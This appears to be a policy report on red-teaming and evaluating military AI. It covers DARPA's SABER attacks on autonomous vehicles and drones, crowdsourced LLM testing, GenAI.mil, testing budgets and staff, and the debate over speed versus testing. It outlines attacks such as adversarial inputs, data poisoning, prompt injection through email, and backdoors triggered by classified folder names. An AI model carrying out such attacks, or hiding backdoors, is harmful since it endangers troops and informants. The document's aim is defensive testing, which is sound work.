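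In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a driverless ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team may combine physical objects, hacking, electronic interference, inputs that deceive the model and attacks on the data used to retrain it. Taking direct control of the steering does not count, because the exercise is meant to find weaknesses in the AI.

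The red team starts without passwords, model weights or hidden access. The programme's formal announcement, also titled DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains that earlier researchers usually gave attackers the weights and perfect control over the picture. A real attacker faces glare, weather and a moving camera, so laboratory results may exaggerate the danger. DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows about its target, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). That would help a commander judge how much more effective attacks become after an enemy captures a vehicle.

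Each exercise has experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The first uses only existing tools and sets a baseline. The programme measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, measured on a common scale. The θs are weights that add up to 1. Bastian wants R to be 10 per cent above the baseline in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

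The formula is more useful for developing a red team than for deciding whether to field a vehicle. With equal weights, and P at 0.6, T at 0.5 and C at 0.4, R is 2. If the team halves its time and cost but slows the vehicle no further, R rises by 43 per cent, to about 2.86. The team has then met its final target, but the vehicle is as vulnerable to a given attack as before, so a commander would need to see P separately.

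No SABER results appear to be public. The exercises concentrate on models that interpret sensor data, so even good results would provide little evidence about language models.

### Crowdsourced testing by the people who do the work

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has tried what it calls crowdsourced AI red teaming. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025) describes a pilot run with Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. The organisers hid the models' names, and the participants used fictional patients.

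They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. This count can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of attempts, and the Pentagon released few details about the findings. The exercise also tested largely for faults that could accidentally harm patients, rather than for ways an enemy could extract secrets. But clinicians can recognise a dangerous answer that a security engineer would accept, and aircraft mechanics or intelligence analysts could do the same for models in their fields.

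A count of flaws would be more useful if two groups searched separately. If one group finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The groups have found 50 of them, so about ten remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one group to find tends to be hard for the other.

The office planned to turn the results into standard datasets for testing future suppliers, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises.

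### Seven months for ChatGPT

The best-known recent example of security testing before release is ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced the project in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* on 9 February 2026. In June one of its officials expected a launch in early July, but the service opened on 31 August.

A former defence official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous" in Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which builds the computing environment, has to find enough computers, keep track of users and their security conditions, and anticipate what they will ask. The NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The seven months therefore included a good deal of building as well as testing.

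This account describes a test of the system around the model more than of the model itself. According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ*, a certified Pentagon red team had earlier tested both the infrastructure and the language models of NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot. Neither the pass marks nor the results for ChatGPT are public, so the long preparation is evidence of effort but not of how well the model resists attack.

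The testing also covered only unclassified use. The Pentagon is developing and testing its classified combat tools separately, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Those projects will face pressure to finish sooner. On launch day, an official told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed".

### Test questions that leak into training

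A test loses its value once the developer has trained on it. Suppose a test uses 1,000 attacks, and the developer has already trained its model to block 400 of them. If the model fails against 5 per cent of new attacks, the test will show a failure rate of only 3 per cent.

The Department of Defense manual deals with this by requiring an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The test set should grow over time and include situations unlike those in training. The same rule would make sense for language models. It would also restrict the use of the standard datasets from the medical pilot, which are no longer a fair test for suppliers who have studied them.

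However, sharing attacks can help suppliers repair their models. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models for this purpose. An agency can do the same and then replace the attacks it has shared. It should also limit how often a supplier can learn its score, because repeated scores gradually reveal what is in a hidden test.

### Programs and people as testers

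Automated testers are the only practical way to run 30,000 trials after every update. Their consistency also makes it easier to compare this month's model with last month's. However, they tend to repeat known kinds of attack. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers adapted to defences with no reported successful attacks and easily got past them.

People are better than software at inventing new attacks, but some are better at it than others. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the 2026 contest, so an agency that judges its campaign by the number of testers or hours may overestimate how thorough it was. It would do better to give a few proven experts time to explore, then have software try variations on what they find. SABER aims for a similar division of labour, with a software agent that recommends attacks for the red team to use.

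Automated testers should improve as models do, and they may eventually outperform human experts. An agency could check this by giving both the same model with the same planted flaws and comparing what they find.

### Testing below the real classification

Public contests and large crowds can test only unclassified systems, but that is enough for some faults. For example, if hidden instructions can hijack an assistant that reads unclassified email, they can probably hijack the same assistant on a secret network.

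Testing the unclassified model cannot show what the fine-tuned one has memorised and might leak. It could also miss a backdoor that responds to a folder name found only on the classified network. Unclassified pictures may be less sharp than the real ones, so paint that fools the image model in testing might not fool the fielded one, or the reverse.

An agency can narrow the gap by building an unclassified twin, which is the same base model fine-tuned on invented reports with the same format, length and amount of repetition as the real ones. A large outside group could attack the twin, and a small cleared team could then try the most successful attacks on the real model. If the two models fail at very different rates, the twin is a poor substitute and the cleared team must do more of the testing itself.

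### Would any system ever pass?

The competitions support the objection that if every leading model fails, strict testing would keep them all out of service. More testing would not solve this. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US civilian cyber security agency CISA, points out that nobody can prove in general how any computer program will behave ahead of time. Armed forces use ordinary software with undiscovered flaws every day.

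The objection holds against a standard of zero failures, but officials can also use test results to decide what a system may do. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes "quantified risks" and "task-based certifications" among its methods, which would allow an official to approve a system for some jobs and not others. An assistant that obeys hidden instructions in 2 per cent of attempts could be used to summarise documents but given no ability to send messages. A recogniser that netting can fool could point out possible vehicles to a person but not choose targets.

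GenAI.mil already has limits of this kind. Officials told Nextgov/FCW that they do not want to use its models for combat, and Military Times reports that Navy guidance forbids entering personal or health information. These limits seem to come from policy, since no published test results explain them.

Limits on use work well when software enforces them and the harm depends on what the model is allowed to do. They work less well if a busy unit can ignore them, and they do nothing once an enemy has the weights. Some test results should therefore block fielding, whatever restrictions the project offers. For example, if testers recover a real informant's name from a recogniser or assistant that will be used at the front, no rule about how soldiers use it will protect the informant once the enemy captures the system.

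## Who would do the testing, and with what staff, money and computers?

If the Pentagon tested every new language model in full before fielding it, it would need about 31 full-time testers, on a rough estimate. Suppose four companies each release six models or updates a year, and the Pentagon runs every release at three classification levels. That makes

4 × 6 × 3 = 72 campaigns a year.

If five testers spend four weeks on each campaign, the year's 72 campaigns take 72 × 5 × 4 = 1,440 tester-weeks. A person works about 46 weeks a year after holidays and training, so the work needs about 31 full-time testers (1,440 ÷ 46). All of these inputs are guesses, but changing them shows which ones matter.

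### What changes the estimate

Fine-tuning affects the workload most. If agencies adapt each release to five missions at each level, the 72 campaigns become 360, and full testing takes 157 people.

Automation and risk tiers would both reduce the number of staff needed. For automation, assume software takes over 60 per cent of the testers' work but needs six engineers to maintain it. For risk tiers, assume that each company's one major release of the year gets a full campaign at all three levels (12 campaigns in total), and that the same five people spend only one week on each of the other 60.

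| Approach | Staff for 72 campaigns | Staff for 360 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| A full campaign every time | 31 | 157 |
| Automation | 19 | 69 |
| Risk tiers | 12 | 59 |
| Both | 11 | 29 |

With 72 campaigns, adding automation to risk tiers saves only one post, because the software needs six engineers however little it does. With 360 campaigns, it halves the staff. Whether automation is worthwhile therefore depends on how many fine-tuned models the armed forces want. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, part of the Pentagon's normal testing. These would suit the 60 lighter checks.

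Risk tiers save more, but someone has to decide which releases are minor. A small change can have large effects, as xAI's change to Grok's instructions apparently did, and a company in a hurry has a reason to call its update minor. The Pentagon could discourage this by running a full testing campaign on a few randomly chosen updates that are supposedly minor.

Staffing for the annual average would also cause delays when releases coincide. If all four companies release a model in the same month, 12 campaigns begin at once and need 60 testers. A staff of 31 can form only six teams, so the last results arrive after eight weeks instead of four. A third of the work is at the highest classification level, so at least ten or eleven of the 31 would need top secret clearances, and some would also need access to particular compartments.

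### Computers and money

Testing a chatbot takes little computing power. Suppose a test campaign runs 30,000 trials of 5,000 tokens each, or 150 million tokens. A server that generates 2,000 tokens a second would finish in about 21 hours. Testing an agent on long tasks might take 100 times as many tokens, which would occupy one server for about 87 days or 20 servers for a little over four days.

Each classification level needs its own machines, because a secret model's answers can't go to an unclassified server for scoring. Machines reserved for testing would often sit idle between rounds of tests. An agency could instead use operational servers at night, as long as the tests can't reach live data or disrupt people's work.

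The total cost of salaries would also be small by military standards. If each tester costs $300,000 a year including overheads, 31 testers would cost about $9 million and 157 would cost about $47 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the president's request at about $1,073 billion, so the smaller team would cost less than a thousandth of one per cent of that. Finding people who have security clearances and are good at breaking AI models would be harder than paying them.

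The committee's opening summary lists munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding among its priorities for extra money, but not AI testing. The Pentagon may still plan to spend money on it, since programmes often pay for tests out of their own budgets. But a programme manager who runs short of money can then cut the tests without Congress noticing, which would be harder if testing had a separate budget line.

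The committee complains that the request funds many core priorities with one-time money. When Congress fails to pass a budget on time, a stopgap law usually continues annual funding but not one-time funding. An agency can use one-time money to buy servers, but it can't easily use it to keep a permanent team of testers.

The House Armed Services Committee draft of the 2027 defence act would let programmes use operating, procurement or research funds at any stage of a software system's life, including testing. A unit could then pay for a new test after an update without first finding research money. The final act may differ.

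### Four possible testers

The Pentagon could give the testing to one central office, leave it to each military service, let the companies test their own models under audit, or hire outside bodies whose staff hold security clearances.

| Who tests | Independence | Access to secrets | Speed | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central office | High, if it does not report to the people buying the model | Good, once its staff join the necessary compartments | Queues form when several models arrive together | Strong on AI, weaker on each mission |
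| Each service | Moderate, because testers and buyers share a chief | Best for the service's own data | Fast for local needs, but services repeat each other's work | Strong on missions, with AI experts spread thinly |
| Companies under audit | Low | Limited to their cleared staff | Fastest, since testing can start before release | Strongest on their own models |
| Outside bodies | High, unless they depend on one customer | Slow to arrange | Depends on contracts and clearances | Strong in specialised methods |

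A central office could spot patterns that nobody else would see, such as two companies' models failing against the same hidden instruction. It could also keep one private set of test questions. But a few dozen people would know the weaknesses of every model the armed forces use, which would make them a prime target for foreign intelligence services.

The services already have test organisations, mainly the Air Force Test Center, the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). They know how a pilot or a gunner will respond to a confusing answer. But a service may not get quick access to data from its own weapons. Air Force officials working on the T-7A training jet had trouble getting data on time, and cybersecurity requirements made large files hard to transfer.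 Testing all 72 combinations in full would take 31 people if done once, but 94 if three services each did it.

Companies can test a model while they are still building it, when repairs are cheapest. An audit would make their results more believable. Each company in the estimate has 18 campaigns a year. Suppose that one of them hides serious failures in three, and that government testers repeat four of the 18 at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the three is

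1 − C(15, 4) ÷ C(18, 4) = 1 − 1,365 ÷ 3,060 ≈ 55 per cent,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k campaigns from n. Auditing all four companies at this rate takes 16 campaigns, or about seven staff. A 55 per cent chance of losing a large contract would deter most companies from lying. It would not reveal faults that an honest company never thought to look for, so the auditors also need time to try attacks of their own.

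Outside bodies could bring in the few people who are exceptionally good at finding new attacks. The White House memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, orders officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. It also calls for partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) warns that slow security clearances, conflicts over intellectual property and better private pay could make the reserve hard to build. An expert who works for one AI company shouldn't test a rival's unreleased model.

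It seems best to split the testing among four groups. Companies would run the routine attacks before delivery, and a small central team would audit that work and run leakage tests on classified models. The military services would run the exercises with real operators, and outside specialists would build tools and search for new attacks. The central team should have the power to withhold a passing result, because otherwise each of the other groups could assume that someone else had checked.

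### The team that Congress ordered

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act comes closest to creating a central authority. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team drawn from several offices by 1 June 2026, led by the chief digital and AI officer. The team must write a standard framework for assessing models that covers performance, test procedures, security and ethical principles. It must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, and write guidelines for models that the department may buy later.

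The framework is due on 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A company that releases six models a year will release about 12 between the act's passage and that final deadline. Basumallik and colleagues criticise the slow timetable but note that Congress sometimes sets unrealistically short ones. They point out that the team must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone, which gives members a chance to press for faster work. There seems to be no public confirmation that the team met its first deadline.

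A "major" system is one that at least 500 people in the department use in a year. Systems used only for research or testing don't count. The threshold keeps the workload manageable, but it could exclude sensitive classified models. A model trained on data from three classified compartments might have only 80 permitted users, yet it could reveal the names of more informants than a chatbot with a million users. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. It would be better for the definition to also cover any system that is trained on classified data or that an enemy could capture, regardless of how many people use it.

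The team may also lack independence, because it includes the officials who buy equipment for the services and the technology officials who want to see it used. They know what the department needs, but they have an incentive to prefer a test that their own projects will pass. A 2026 reorganisation strengthened that incentive. DefenseScoop reports that the AI office, DARPA and the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test ranges, now all work under Emil Michael, who is also driving the adoption of AI.

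The AI office is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In February 2026, the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said this was because the division was busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. The seven vacancies are for policy staff rather than red-team testers, but an office that can't fill them may also struggle to hire 31 specialists with rarer skills.

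Section 6602 of the same act separately requires intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI they buy or build. The law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Congress gave them little guidance on how to do it.

### Test methods and places to test

NSPM-11 was supposed to produce common testing methods sooner. It gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the intelligence director until 3 October 2026 to submit standard ways of testing and verifying national security AI. Two White House officials then review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. None appeared to be public by early December.

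The memorandum also asked for a plan by 3 September to give the agencies enough computing power, and for that plan to include an AI test range, a controlled place, physical or simulated, where testers can attack a system without endangering anyone. The memorandum makes this "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress must still provide the money. No finished range has been announced. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, including a range, skilled people and computers.

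Section 217 of the negotiated 2027 defence bill from the U.S. House of Representatives includes regional test hubs. In the House committee's May version, the Test Resource Management Center would have 180 days to make a digital list of every test facility in the country that the Pentagon and its partners could use, including university and company sites, with contacts for booking. The centre could also choose to set up regional hubs in the United States or abroad, in places with realistic threats and weather, but the section provided no money for them. The negotiated terms may differ.

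Hubs would help most with image and sensor models, because a small company can't build its own Arctic test range. People testing language models mainly need an isolated network, which could be anywhere.

### The cuts to the independent test office

The Pentagon already has an independent test authority, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of weapons scandals, and the director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress. The office mainly oversees weapon programmes, so its capacity matters more for AI on drones and vehicles than for office chatbots.

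On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the memo said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the fielding of weapons. The memo also allowed the office 15 military staff and one senior leader, and projected savings of $300 million a year.

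The office's staffing has recovered slightly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 civilian positions in January 2026. The cyber assessment programme, whose work is probably the closest to AI red teaming, fell from ten posts to five and then returned to nine. The land warfare group fell from 19 to four and then rose only to five. The office also closed a directorate whose duties included emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

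The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or finished tests. But the number of programmes per civilian post rose from 2.1 to 3.8. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify any case where this had happened.

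The cuts also left the office with fewer secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes. Hegseth's order ended the office's contractor support, including work by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff lost access to the data for about two months. An agency that hires outside testers for AI should therefore keep its own copy of the questions, results and tested weights.

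Testers also need some seniority, because they may have to tell a general that a favourite project has failed. The office's senior deputy directors had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. After Hegseth abolished those posts, less senior staff took on the deputies' duties alongside their own.

Congress has pushed back. The 2026 defence act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and WilmerHale notes that another section forbids eliminating the cyber red teams that support operational tests unless the secretary first sends Congress a certification. In a letter to Hegseth published in August, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the department was not meeting the funding requirement (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also objected that the testing office's unclassified annual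 reports had disappeared from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also covers the removal. Judging by its title, section 212 of the negotiated 2027 bill concerns the deputy directors and the availability of the annual reports.

Extra money alone may not restore oversight. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million, slightly more than the estimated cost of 31 AI testers, to oversee more programmes on a fast-track buying route. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes. Staff feared that the services could use the fast route to avoid tests required by law. If AI projects can choose a route with fewer tests, the most rushed projects will probably choose it.

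### Is delay the greater danger?

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo treats delay as riskier than imperfect AI. The reasoning is that rivals are also adopting AI, armed forces learn by using it, and a good model can't protect anyone while it awaits approval. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the memo's call for officials to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables".

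The memo supports this with new powers. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth listed testing among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks" and promised to measure every month how fast the main AI projects were moving. The board could not cancel the assessments required by Section 1533, but it could presumably waive many of the detailed methods, because those come from the department's own manuals.

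Critics particularly dislike that power. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, argues that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that projects can negotiate. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by whether the technology works. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that proper testing usually takes much longer than the four large AI contracts of 2025 allowed. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as AI that works in operations.

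Hegseth is right that delay has a cost, and the critics seldom try to measure it. A simple comparison helps. Testing is worth the wait if

q × H > t × b,

where q is the chance that the test catches a serious fault that would otherwise reach users, H is the harm the fault would do, t is the delay in weeks, and b is the weekly benefit of having the new model. If a campaign takes four weeks and has a 5 per cent chance of catching such a fault, the harm must be worth more than 4 ÷ 0.05 = 80 weeks of benefit. An occasional bad summary of a public document is nowhere near that. The exposure of an informant, or a drone that can't see a repainted tank, easily could be.

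A two-day automated check with a 3 per cent chance of catching the fault is worth the delay if the fault's harm would outweigh about ten weeks of the system's benefit. Quick checks therefore make sense for almost every release, with long testing campaigns for the dangerous ones.

The comparison also shows where the memo's argument is weak. Once a unit has a working model, b is only the difference between the new version and the old one, because people can keep using the old one during the tests. The argument from delay is therefore strongest for a unit that has no AI at all, and much weaker for the sixth update of the year. (An update that closes a security hole is an exception.)

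Testing also causes less delay than people blame on it. In December 2025 GAO reported that weapon programmes had cited problems found during testing as a source of delay. Those problems would have existed without the tests, and soldiers might have found them instead. GAO recommends involving testers early, and found that the policies for the Pentagon's main buying routes largely leave this out. For AI, early involvement would mean giving testers access to a model before its public release.

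Without a preview, the next deadline could be very tight. The House committee's draft would set a goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, and it includes adversarial testing in that process. A four-week test campaign would leave two days for repairs, approval and installation.
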